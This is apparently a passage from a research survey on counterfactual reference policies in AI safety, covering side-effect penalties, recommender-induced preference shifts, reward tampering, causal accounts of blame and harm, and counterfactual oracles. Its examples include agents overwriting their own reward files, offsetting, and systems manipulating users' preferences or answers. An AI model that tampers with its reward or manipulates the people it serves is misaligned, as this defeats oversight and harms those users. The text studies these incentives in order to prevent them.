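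Armstrong and colleagues' construction and Everitt and colleagues' twin network both branch the reference world from the actual one at the start, so the two can become very different. After a year, the agent may have led the user to meet people and make decisions that the user in the reference world did not. A reward function that suits the reference world may then fit the actual one badly.

Farquhar and colleagues' baselines branch from the current state at each decision. This keeps the comparison close to the agent's actual situation, but it also makes every earlier change part of the baseline, no matter who caused it. If the agent has stepped on the diamond tile, the new baseline starts with both parameters at +1, and a stationary reference policy leaves them there.

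Research on side effects, the unnecessary disruptions that an agent causes while doing a task, shows what is at stake. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $d$ measures how far the actual state is from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ weights the penalty. The paper compares three baselines.

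The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began. In one gridworld, a restaurant conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, and can do so just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt. It interferes with a change that it did not cause and that nobody wanted to prevent.

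The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that baseline too, so the agent leaves the dish alone. In another gridworld, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. After collecting its reward, the agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

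The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent receives the penalty for saving the vase once, at the same time as the reward, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. But comparing the actual state directly with the baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a vase on its way to breaking. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate forward from both states, with the agent inactive, and count the differences that appear later.

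Penalties on changes to a reward function would create similar incentives. If a user revises a robot's goals on her own initiative, the starting-state baseline penalizes the robot for as long as the revision lasts, which gives it a reason to prevent the revision. If the revision would instead follow from the robot's honest report, the robot may gain under the inaction baseline by making the report and then talking her out of the revision. The stepwise baseline removes that motive, but without the forward simulation it would miss a remark on Monday that leads her to rewrite the goals on Friday, because by then both of the worlds it compares include the remark.

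These incentives arise because a penalty depends on the actual reward function. An agent that scores events with a counterfactual reward function gains nothing by restoring the actual one. This holds for any branch time, though the branch time still determines which function the agent uses.

### Safe preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use a reference to set limits for a recommender without saying which preferences are good. They list "safe shifts", which are changes in users' preferences that they somewhat trust, and treat large departures from them as a reason to investigate. A departure need not be harmful, and because no list of safe shifts is complete, the method will sometimes penalise a harmless system.

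Their measure of departure compares two scores for the same items. Let $x_t^\pi$ be the item a user chooses at time $t$ from what recommender $\pi$ shows, $u_t^\pi$ the preferences the user has by then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences the user would have had under a safe shift. Both items and preferences are lists of numbers, and multiplying them together gives the value of the item to the user. The distance is

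$$D=\sum_t\mathbb E\big[(x_t^\pi)^{\mathsf T}u_t^\pi-(x_t^\pi)^{\mathsf T}u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

It is large when users like what they see only because the system has changed their tastes.

Carroll and colleagues use two references. One is the user's initial preferences, which they call very crude because people often change their minds for good reasons. The other is the natural preference shift, which is ideally how preferences would develop if users could see and understand all available content and had full control over their own development. Nobody can collect data from such users, so the researchers substitute users of a random recommender.

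The experiment used simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users behave more predictably in some regions of the circle, so a recommender that plans ahead can get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. The penalised systems maximised an equally weighted sum of ordinary engagement and the value of the chosen items under each reference. The table gives average totals for systems that learned directly from the simulated users. "Short-sighted" systems consider only the next recommendation.

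| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the system that planned ahead moved users' preferences into one small region. It got the highest engagement, but the items it led users to choose had negative value when judged by the preferences those users would have had under a random recommender. The penalty reduced its engagement by about 30% and kept preferences much closer to both references.

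The sum improved partly because the penalised systems were trained on exactly that quantity. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a system planning ahead could gain by shifting preferences. The results show that a recommender can stay near a chosen reference and keep most of its engagement, but not that the reference was a good one. Under the random recommender, preferences stayed fairly diffuse but drifted towards the region opposite the one the ordinary systems favoured. Carroll and colleagues describe combining several measures as a way of hedging their bets about the value of preference change.

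### Objectives based on natural shifts

Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask whether any such standard gives acceptable behaviour in general. They assume that the designers know every reward function a person might come to have and how each arises, which removes the problem of estimation. Three of the eight objectives they compare use inaction as the reference.

The natural-shifts objective scores the events at each step with the reward functions the person might have had by then under inaction, weighted by their probabilities:

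$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing and $H$ is the number of steps. Unlike an objective that always uses the person's initial reward function, this one allows people to develop, but it does not aim for any improvement beyond what they would have reached alone. As the clickbait and poet examples showed, it can also lead the agent to change people's actual preferences in order to satisfy the ones they would otherwise have had.

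Another objective forbids that by allowing only policies that leave the distribution over reward functions exactly as it would be under inaction. It scores each moment by the person's reward function at that moment. The constraint prevents the agent from influencing people in the sense Carroll and colleagues define, but it may also prevent the agent from doing much else. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy is to do nothing.

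The remaining objective allows influence if every reward function approves. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total reward expected from policy $\pi$ when a single reward function $\theta$ scores the whole course of events. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\text{ the person could come to have.}$$

Among these policies, the objective selects one for which no alternative does better under one reward function without doing worse under another. The reference policy sets the minimum benefit a policy must provide. A tutor could change a student's outlook considerably if the student would approve of the change both before and after it.

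Suppose a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises the total of his ratings, each based on his views at the time, comes out ahead from the third exposure, so with a long enough horizon it converts him. Under the natural-shifts objective, the system leaves Bob alone, because he would keep his original view if it did nothing. Requiring unanimous approval also rules out exposing him, because the original Bob objects. This requirement is so restrictive that if Bob began as a believer, the system couldn't help him stop believing, because the believer would object.

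### Whether the choice can be neutral

The argument that reference policies are neutral is that designers can use them without ranking people's values. Farquhar and colleagues want to avoid specifying which political views or tastes a user should have, and comparing against what would have happened anyway lets them do so. The 2022 recommender study takes a similar approach, keeping the system close to preference shifts that seem tolerable because nobody knows which shifts are good. Unanimous approval goes further, since it favours no single reward function and guarantees that none of a person's possible selves fares worse in expectation than under inaction.

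Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude instead that judgements about proper influence are hard to avoid. Bob's case seems clear because the story concerns conspiracy theories. But the same numbers could describe someone who dreads exercise and comes to love it, and many people would welcome that influence. A rule based only on the mathematical structure cannot approve of one and reject the other. Using inaction as the reference policy favours the original preferences in both cases.

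Other reference policies also depend on value judgements. The ideal behind natural preference shifts is a well-informed person in control of what they see, and choosing that ideal means taking a view on how preferences ought to change. A policy that asks the mother gives her authority over the career, and a policy that visits the user gives the user authority over the robot. Farquhar and colleagues' method avoids ranking states, but it still depends on an ethical choice of which states to protect.

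The two positions are partly about different judgements. Designers can stay neutral about what a person should want while taking a definite view of how the person should come to want it. The gridworlds are evidence against any stronger claim of neutrality, because changing only the reference policy reversed the task in both.

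## Judging a change to the reward after it has happened

The schemes described so far work in advance, by changing an agent's incentives. Once a reward function has been corrupted, its engineers need to know whether the agent caused the corruption. Depending on the answer, they may retrain the agent, repair a program or withdraw somebody's access. A simple test is to compare the agent with a reference policy. The agent caused the corruption if the reward function would have been sound had the reference policy acted instead.

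Let $C$ be 1 if the function is corrupt when the engineers inspect it and 0 if it is sound. Let $\epsilon$ stand for the random terms of that run, $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $\bar\pi$ for the reference policy. The agent meets the test when

$$C_\pi(\epsilon)=1\quad\text{and}\quad C_{\bar\pi}(\epsilon)=0.$$

As before, the comparison keeps the random terms fixed, and the verdict also depends on the protected variable and the branch time.

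Suppose a warehouse robot keeps its reward parameters in a file, and at noon it overwrites them so that it earns reward for standing still. Engineers inspect the file at one o'clock. The reference policy carries boxes and never opens the file, and nothing else would have altered it that day. Under the reference policy, the engineers would have found the file intact, so the robot's change meets the test for tampering, as it should.

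Lawyers call the general form of this the but-for test, under which an act causes an injury if the injury would not have happened but for the act. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury claims, traces the idea to David Hume, and explains why the test fails.

### A backup cause and an omission

Suppose a software fault makes the warehouse computer check the file at 12:01 and, if the parameters are still correct, replace them with the same wrong ones the robot writes. The robot overwrites the file at noon, so the fault changes nothing. Under the reference policy, the fault would have corrupted the file, and the engineers would have found the same wrong parameters at one o'clock. By the simple test, the robot is therefore not responsible. The fault isn't responsible either, since removing it would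 have left the robot's changes in place.

The engineers could ask about the state of the file 30 seconds after noon, before the fault would have occurred. That gives the right answer here only because the two events happen at different times. If the fault occurred at noon whenever the robot did not act, no choice of inspection time would help.

The second problem is that the robot can meet the test for corrupting the file by failing to act. This time a rounding error slowly shifts the parameters, and the reference policy checks the file every hour and repairs it. The robot carries boxes all day and never opens the file. The file would have been sound under the reference policy, so the robot meets the test. That result is reasonable if maintaining the file was the robot's job, but strange if it wasn't. If the reference policy only carried boxes, the robot would not meet the test, even though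 it had behaved the same way.

### Holding the backup cause fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, the relation between one particular event and another that it brought about. It handles the backup cause by allowing comparisons in which some things stay as they actually were. In the version that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

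1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if the event had gone differently while those variables kept their actual values, the outcome would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

Let $A=1$ if the robot overwrites the file, $R=1$ if the fault is present and $B=1$ if the fault overwrites the file. Then

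$$B=R(1-A),\qquad C=\max(A,B).$$

Halpern and Hitchcock use these equations for an assassin who poisons a drink while a backup assassin stands ready. On the actual run, $A=1$, $R=1$, $B=0$ and $C=1$. Setting $A$ to 0 makes $B=1$, so the file is still corrupt. But setting $A$ to 0 while holding $B$ at its actual value of 0 gives $C=0$, so the robot's overwriting is an actual cause of the corruption. The fault's presence is not, because with $R=0$ the robot still overwrites the file.

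This resembles a path-specific effect. The robot affected the file directly and also protected it from the fault by acting first. Holding $B$ fixed leaves out the second effect, which had been hiding the first.

The definition does not help with the omission. Let $H=1$ if the parameters drift and $W=1$ if the robot repairs them, so that $C=H(1-W)$. When $H=1$, changing $W$ from 0 to 1 makes the file sound, so the robot's inaction is an actual cause whatever its duties were. The definition does not limit the comparison to a reference policy, so the robot's failure to take an available action counts against it whenever that action would have saved the file.

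### Ranking worlds by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that no definition based only on such equations can match people's judgements. In one of their examples, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The equations have the same form as those for a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have started the fire alone. People call both the lightning and the match causes of the fire, but most would deny that the antidote caused the man's survival.

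They therefore add a ranking of worlds, where a world is one assignment of values to the variables in the model. Write $s\succeq s'$ if world $s$ is at least as normal as world $s'$. Some pairs of worlds may be unordered. A witness is an altered world that shows an event to be a cause, and it now counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. The ranking also grades causes, so an event with a more normal best witness is a better cause. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what moral rules, laws and policies require.

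Their example of an omission is a neighbour who does not water a homeowner's flowers in hot weather. Some philosophers deny that omissions are ever causes, which amounts to ranking the world where the neighbour waters the flowers below the actual one. Others think the answer depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water them, for instance because she had promised to. On that view, a promise raises the rank of the world where she does. Halpern (2008) reasons similarly in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* about a patient whom nobody treats. Among the doctors, only the one assigned to him is a cause of his continued sickness.

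Experiments support the idea that people judge causes this way. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told people about a receptionist who ran out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant had each taken one. Only the assistant was allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to +3, people agreed that the professor caused the problem (2.2 on average) and disagreed that the assistant did (−1.2). In a version where both were allowed, the ratings were closer together.

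A reference policy can supply part of such a ranking. Other things being equal, a world where the robot does what the reference policy would do counts as more normal than one where it does something else. Halpern and Hitchcock do not discuss reward functions, but applying their rules to the warehouse gives the following verdicts.

| What the robot does | What the reference policy does | Responsible by the simple test? | Cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition? | Cause once the reference policy ranks the worlds? |
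|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the file | Leaves the file alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overwrites the file just before the fault would | Leaves the file alone | No | Yes | Yes, if it is normal for the fault not to strike |
| Ignores the drift | Repairs the file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores the drift | Carries boxes | No | Yes | No |

With this ranking, a robot that does exactly what the reference policy would have done is never a cause, because every witness requires it to do something less normal. That protects a robot with no maintenance duties, but if the reference policy neglects the file, any robot that neglects it in the same way is also excused.

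The second row needs its condition because a reference policy ranks only the robot's conduct. The witness is a world in which the robot leaves the file alone and the fault is present but does nothing. Halpern and Hitchcock treat it as normal for the backup assassin to hold back, since poisoning drinks is wrong and unusual. Engineers would similarly have to judge that it is normal for the fault to do nothing. If the computer rewrote the file at 12:01 every day, the witness would be more normal in the robot's conduct but less normal in the computer's. It could then not be ranked against the actual world, and the robot would no longer count as a cause.

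A reference policy also helps little when several parties are at fault. Suppose an engineer carelessly left the file open to changes and the robot then overwrote it. Both are causes, and the better cause is the one that departed further from the norm. In law, Halpern and Hitchcock rank negligence as the smallest departure, followed by recklessness and then deliberate wrongdoing. A reference policy for the robot shows that the robot departed from its own standard, but not whether that was worse than the engineer's carelessness.

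Engineers cannot define the reference policy as "whatever does not corrupt the reward function" and then use it to decide who corrupted the function, because that definition is circular. They have to describe the policy by its actions, such as "carries boxes and never opens the file". Similarly, if an office runs out of pens, a rule about who may take them helps to decide who caused the shortage, because anyone can check first whether somebody broke the rule. A rule against causing problems doesn't help, because nobody can tell who broke it without first deciding who caused the shortage.

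### Blame and intention

Causing a corruption is different from deserving blame for it or intending it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base blame on what an agent could have expected beforehand. For an action $a$, an alternative $a'$ and a bad outcome $\varphi$, they start from

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi}=\max\big(0,\;P(\varphi\mid do(a))-P(\varphi\mid do(a'))\big),$$

the amount by which $a$ made the outcome more likely than $a'$ would have. They reduce this if $a'$ would have cost more than $a$, and the degree of blame is the largest result over all the alternatives.

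Suppose there was a 30% chance that the software fault was present and would take effect. Overwriting the file makes corruption certain, while leaving it alone gives a 0.3 probability of corruption, so with equal costs the robot's degree of blame is 0.7. If the fault was certain to take effect, the degree of blame is 0, even though the robot is an actual cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result for a man who votes for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway, but they doubt that anyone could be so certain of the army's success. The probabilities need not be the agent's own, and for a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug, they would use the probabilities he should have had.

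This definition of blame considers every alternative, so it doesn't use a default action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do measure praise against a default action, typically doing nothing, because it would be odd to praise someone who did nothing for a passer-by's survival just because he could have shot the passer-by. By that standard, a robot earns no praise for leaving its reward file alone.

Their account of intention uses a reference set, a list of actions the agent might have taken instead. The agent intended the smallest set of effects that, if guaranteed to happen anyway, would have made some action in the reference set at least as good for the agent as the action taken. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with another job at the same pay that would please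 his parents, he intends only to impress her.

The rocks-and-diamonds board shows the same dependence on the reference action. The agent earns 3 per step by flipping the diamond parameter and pushing all three objects into the goal area. If the only reference action is to push the same objects without touching the tile, it yields 1 per step as things stand and 3 if the flip is guaranteed. The agent therefore intended to flip the parameter, but not to move the objects. If the only reference action is to stay put, guaranteeing the flip alone yields nothing because the goal area is empty, so the agent intended both. The agent intended the tampering in each case, but only the first comparison distinguishes it from moving the objects.

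*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reference set but corrects two faults in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner identify the particular outcomes an agent intends. Suppose a recommender earns its best result when a user happens to fall asleep with the app running. Under the earlier definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only in that case, which it cannot influence, and does not intend the viewing it actually brings about. Under the paper's definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. The outcome must also lie on a causal path from the decision to the agent's utility, which is the same graphical condition as for an instrumental control incentive.

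Their correction gives an awkward result in the backup case. If the robot knows that the fault will occur and cannot stop it, the file will be corrupt at one o'clock whatever the robot does, so under their definition the robot does not intentionally cause that corruption. It may still intend to collect the extra reward during the minute before the fault would have occurred. A robot that doesn't know about the fault can intend the corruption itself. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, by contrast, think a poisoner can intend his victim's death even if he is certain that somebody would otherwise make him shoot the victim.

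Ward and colleagues also give a version that requires no knowledge of the agent's goals. Investigators guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. On the board, they could set the diamond parameter to +1 in advance and watch whether the agent still heads for the tile. This version matches the original only if the agent adapts optimally to every such change and switches policy only for a strict gain. In one trial, the language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence named the explosive, so it may have changed what the model thought the text was or how it weighed helpfulness against harm.

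### Harm measured from a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, ask how much worse off an action leaves a person than a default action $\bar a$ would have. If action $a$ led to outcome $y$, the harm is

$$h=\mathbb E\big[\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,y^*)-U(a,y)\}\mid a,y\big],$$

where $U$ is the person's utility and $y^*$ is the outcome the default action would have produced on the same run. Suppose half the people with a disease die without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to 80% survival, but the first never kills anybody who would have lived. The second does so in 10% of cases, so its expected harm is 0.1 when the default is no treatment.

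Whether an omission harms someone depends on the default. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she normally hasn't harmed him, because the default is that she keeps them. But if she is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so withholding them harms him. Similarly, a robot that lets its reward function drift harms its user if the default is to repair the function, but not if the default is to carry boxes.

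Richens and colleagues deal with backup causes by measuring harm along chosen causal paths, and they admit that this requires a further choice about which paths to count. Suppose a robot installs a slightly bad reward function, which prevents an intruder from installing a very bad one. The user's utility is 2 with the original function, 1 with the robot's and 0 with the intruder's. Overall, the robot has done no harm, but if we leave out its effect on the intruder, it has done a harm of 1. Richens and colleagues give two stories with this structure, one about thieves and one about a mercy killing. They find the path-specific answer natural for the thieves and the overall answer natural for the mercy killing.

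*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. In Richens and colleagues' restatement, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and is an actual cause of that outcome when another action could have led to a better one. The default level is meant to separate harming someone from failing to benefit them. Withholding a benefit does no harm if the default equals what the person has without it, but can be harmful if the default is higher.

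Richens and colleagues object that this definition counts some harmless choices as harm. In their counterexample, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy marksman shoots the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second marksman would have shot the soldier instead. If the second marksman's inaction is held fixed, a rescue would have worked, so the definition treats the officer's choice as an actual cause of the death and counts it as harm. Richens and colleagues are defending a rival definition, and were unsure whether Beckers and colleagues meant theirs to cover cases with several outcomes.

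The counterexample matters for reward functions because it depends on the same step that solved the backup case. Suppose a robot leaves a drifting file alone, and opening the file to repair it would have caused a crash that corrupted it anyway. If we hold fixed the fact that no crash happened, the robot's inaction counts as an actual cause, even though nothing the robot could have done would have saved the file. The simple test gives the better answer here, because the file would also have been corrupt under a reference policy that tried to repair it.

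### How much the default decides

The common complaint about these definitions is that their verdicts depend on the choice of default. Halpern and Hitchcock expect readers to object that norms make causation subjective and value-laden, and in their companion paper, *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), they accept that the ranking adds a subjective element. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that a free choice of reference set may seem ad hoc. According to Richens and colleagues, some philosophers reject comparative accounts of harm because it is not always clear which comparison to make. Beckers and colleagues concede that reasonable people can disagree about the right default, and so about whether there was harm.

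Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are objective because anyone can, in principle, test them by intervening. Assigning responsibility afterwards is different, and a lawyer who claims that some conduct was normal has to argue for it. Richens and colleagues compare the default to the control group in a drug trial. The size of a drug's effect is also undefined until someone specifies the alternative, yet few people conclude that drug effects are arbitrary.

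These replies are convincing where the parties, such as a shop assistant and a customer who has paid, already share a standard, but weaker where they dispute it. Engineers who choose a reference policy after an incident can reach almost any verdict they like on an omission. Committing to a policy beforehand prevents this, but a policy chosen to supply good feedback may be a poor standard of care. For example, the gridworld's user might notice and repair any fault if the agent followed the reference policy and stayed beside them. By the simple test, an agent that leaves to collect diamonds is then responsible for every fault that goes unrepaired.

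## Estimating what would have happened under the reference policy

Even after designers choose a reference policy, they have to infer what would have happened under it, because either the agent or the reference policy chooses the actions on any given run.

The inference starts from a causal graph, which shows the variables that an action can affect. It also assumes that the mechanisms in the graph work the same way in both worlds. If a user answers questions differently around the agent than around the reference policy, the agent can learn little about the reference world by watching her. Everitt and colleagues' method therefore requires mechanisms that are stable and that the agent can learn. The agent also needs evidence about hidden facts that the two worlds share, such as what the user wants.

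### Inferring, replacing and predicting

Suppose a user wants either diamonds or rocks, and the agent initially thinks both equally likely. The reference policy would ask her which she wants, and her answer would determine the implemented reward function, even though she misspeaks one time in ten. Instead of asking, the agent brings her a diamond, and she smiles. Users smile at a diamond 80% of the time if they want diamonds and 20% of the time if they want rocks. The agent can now estimate its counterfactual reward function in the same three steps as counterfactual reward modelling.

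1. It infers the hidden fact. The probability that she wants diamonds rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.
2. It replaces the policy. In the model, the question takes the place of the gift, while her wishes stay as inferred. The smile drops out, because nobody brings her a diamond in the reference world.
3. It predicts what follows. She would say "diamonds" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

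If a diamond is worth +1 when she says "diamonds" and −1 when she says "rocks", the agent values it at 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. Without the first step, the agent would value a diamond at 0.

The calculation fails if the gift made her want diamonds. Her wishes would then differ between the two worlds, and the figure of 0.8 would describe a user who does not exist in the reference world.

An agent usually has to learn the mechanisms from experience, and a model can fit that experience perfectly but still be useless for estimating what would have happened under the reference policy. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a model that stores the outcome of every recorded step in a giant table and ignores the action, so it would predict the same future under any policy. A preference for compact models usually excludes such tables, especially if the record is large and includes random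 exploration.

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* uses counterfactual inference to train agents. Its algorithm uses a causal model to work out how logged episodes of real experience would have gone under other actions. According to the paper, it starts from real episodes because simulating plausible experience from scratch is hard in complex environments and often gives biased results.

### What experiments cannot reveal

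Even unlimited experiments may not determine what would have happened on a particular run. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) construct two small models that show why in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. Their variables are abstract, but here they represent a user who may correct a reward function. She is in one of three equally likely moods, which nobody can observe. The table shows whether she makes the correction.

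| Mood | Model 1, reference policy acts | Model 1, agent acts | Model 2, reference policy acts | Model 2, agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | No | No | No |

In both models, she makes the correction two-thirds of the time under the reference policy and one-third of the time under the agent's policy. No experiment can distinguish the models, because each trial runs only one of the two policies.

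Suppose the agent acts and she corrects the function. In either model, she must be in the first mood. In Model 1, she would not have made the correction under the reference policy, so the agent's influence counts against it. In Model 2, she would have made it anyway, so the correction is legitimate. The two models therefore give opposite verdicts on the same experimental evidence.

A quantity is identifiable from experiments if every model with the same causal graph and the same experimental results gives it the same value. Avin and his co-authors worked out when this holds for path-specific effects. Take the effect of $X$ on $Y$ along permitted paths, and suppose that no random term affects more than one variable. Experiments cannot identify the effect if and only if there is some other variable $W$ with

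- a permitted path from $X$ to $W$,
- a permitted path from $W$ to $Y$, and
- a forbidden path from $W$ to $Y$.

If some random terms affect several variables, such a $W$ still prevents identification, but the absence of one no longer guarantees identification. Farquhar and colleagues restate the condition in reverse, saying that identification fails when there is no such variable, but their example fits the original condition.

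Avin and colleagues call $W$ a recanting witness because it behaves as though $X$ had changed along the permitted path and as though $X$ had not changed along the forbidden path. Calculating the effect therefore requires the probability that, on the same run, $W$ would take one value if $X$ changed and another if it did not. The two models of the user give different values for this kind of probability.

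Their medical example concerns AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, meaning it has to behave in two ways at once, because its direct effect on survival is permitted but its effect through antibiotics is forbidden. Experiments cannot answer this question, but they can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

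Linear models are an exception because the effect along each path is a product of fixed coefficients, and the effects of separate paths add up. Experiments can therefore identify the effect along each path even when there is a recanting witness.

### Plans with more than one step

An agent that makes one decision with an immediate result avoids the problem. Its designers need to delete only the arrow from the action to the delicate state, so no intermediate variable carries influence both ways.

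With a second step, the robust state becomes a recanting witness. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the agent's first action $A_1$ affects its position, which is part of $S_2$. That position helps determine which objects the agent can push next, along the permitted path $A_1\to S_2\to S_3\to R_3$. It also determines whether the user corrects the reward parameters, along the forbidden path $A_1\to S_2\to\Theta_3\to R_3$. The path-specific objective uses the position that results from the agent's move to determine what the agent can push, and the position that would have resulted from the default action to determine whether the user corrects the parameters.

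Nothing in the gridworld happens by chance, so designers could find the parameters exactly by running the reference policy once from the same starting position. When chance matters, they need further assumptions or a simulator.

A simulator draws its own random numbers, so its operators can save them and rerun an episode with the reference policy choosing the actions. This gives an exact answer for the simulated world. The answer applies to the real world only to the extent that the simulator models chance correctly, and matching experimental results can't establish that, because a simulator built on Model 1 and one built on Model 2 would both pass every test.

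Farquhar and colleagues mention that assuming counterfactual independence would restore identification, and say designers can assume it in simulated environments. Under this assumption, the user's response to the agent carries no information about how she would have responded to the reference policy, so the probability that she would have corrected the function under that policy is two-thirds, whatever she did on the actual run. After an actual correction, Model 1 puts this probability at 0 and Model 2 puts it at 1, so the assumption changes the estimate, and experiments cannot check it.

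Designers may also be able to accept a range of probabilities instead of an exact one. If a user corrects the function 90% of the time under the reference policy and 80% of the time under the agent, she would correct it under both in at least 70% of runs. When she corrects it under the agent, the probability that she would also have done so under the reference policy is therefore between 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and 1. With the frequencies in the table, the same reasoning gives an uninformative range from 0 to 1.

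Another response is to replace comparisons across worlds with questions that future randomised trials could answer, as *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) does. Under a standard class of causal models, the two approaches remain closely tied except when there is a recanting witness. Designers of agents that plan several steps ahead therefore cannot assume that the testable question has the same answer as the original question.

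Some schemes, such as Armstrong et al.'s counterfactual learning process, need only averages. That process uses the probability of each outcome under the reference policy in a given environment, which repeated trials can estimate. More accurate world models would help here too, but however much data they learned from, they would not settle which of the two models describes the user, because a record of what follows each action does not distinguish the two.

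Farquhar and colleagues accept that their baselines will sometimes be inaccurate. A bad estimate sets the wrong standard for the agent, but creates no reason to tamper as long as the agent's action cannot change the estimate.

### Letting the reference case happen at random

Designers can also make the reference case occur in some episodes and learn from those. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply this idea in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. An oracle can earn reward for accuracy by giving a self-fulfilling answer, or it can use its answer to manipulate its readers. Their counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody will read its answer.

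Each episode begins with a question about some measurable quantity $F$, such as a company's profit, and the oracle gives an answer $o$. A random process then decides what happens to the answer. Usually, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally there is an erasure event, $E$. Nobody reads the answer, and an automated system waits for the true value and scores the answer against it. With $I_E$ equal to 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, the reward is

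$$R=I_E\,S(F,o).$$

Here $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle maximizes its expected score by stating the expected value of $F$. The negative squared error, $-(F-o)^2$, gives the same best answer. Since the oracle can receive a reward only in erased episodes, its best answer is $\mathbb E(F\mid E)$, the expected value when nobody reads the answer. The oracle's answer cannot change this value. Everitt and colleagues draw this as a twin network in which the actual world has no influence on the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

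Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the forecast. When people did see it, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if people saw a forecast of 6. The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from erased episodes.

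Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the others. The design should produce this result, because the oracle was predicting profits in a world without its forecasts. Under the same rules, an oracle rewarded for accuracy when people read its answers would do best to forecast 10.5 for that company. The forecast would be perfectly accurate, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but largely because the forecast itself had affected the profit.

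The method needs many episodes. If one episode in a hundred ends in erasure, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 episodes, and people get no answer in 1,000 of them. More frequent erasures speed up learning but leave more questions unanswered. The oracle can answer several questions in one episode, so that all of the answers can be scored after a single erasure.

Erased episodes also need real outcomes, so researchers who ask whether a medical treatment will work must be willing to test it even when they cannot read the answer. They also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict what would happen once people had read the second oracle's answer, so its forecast would no longer describe what would happen without oracles.

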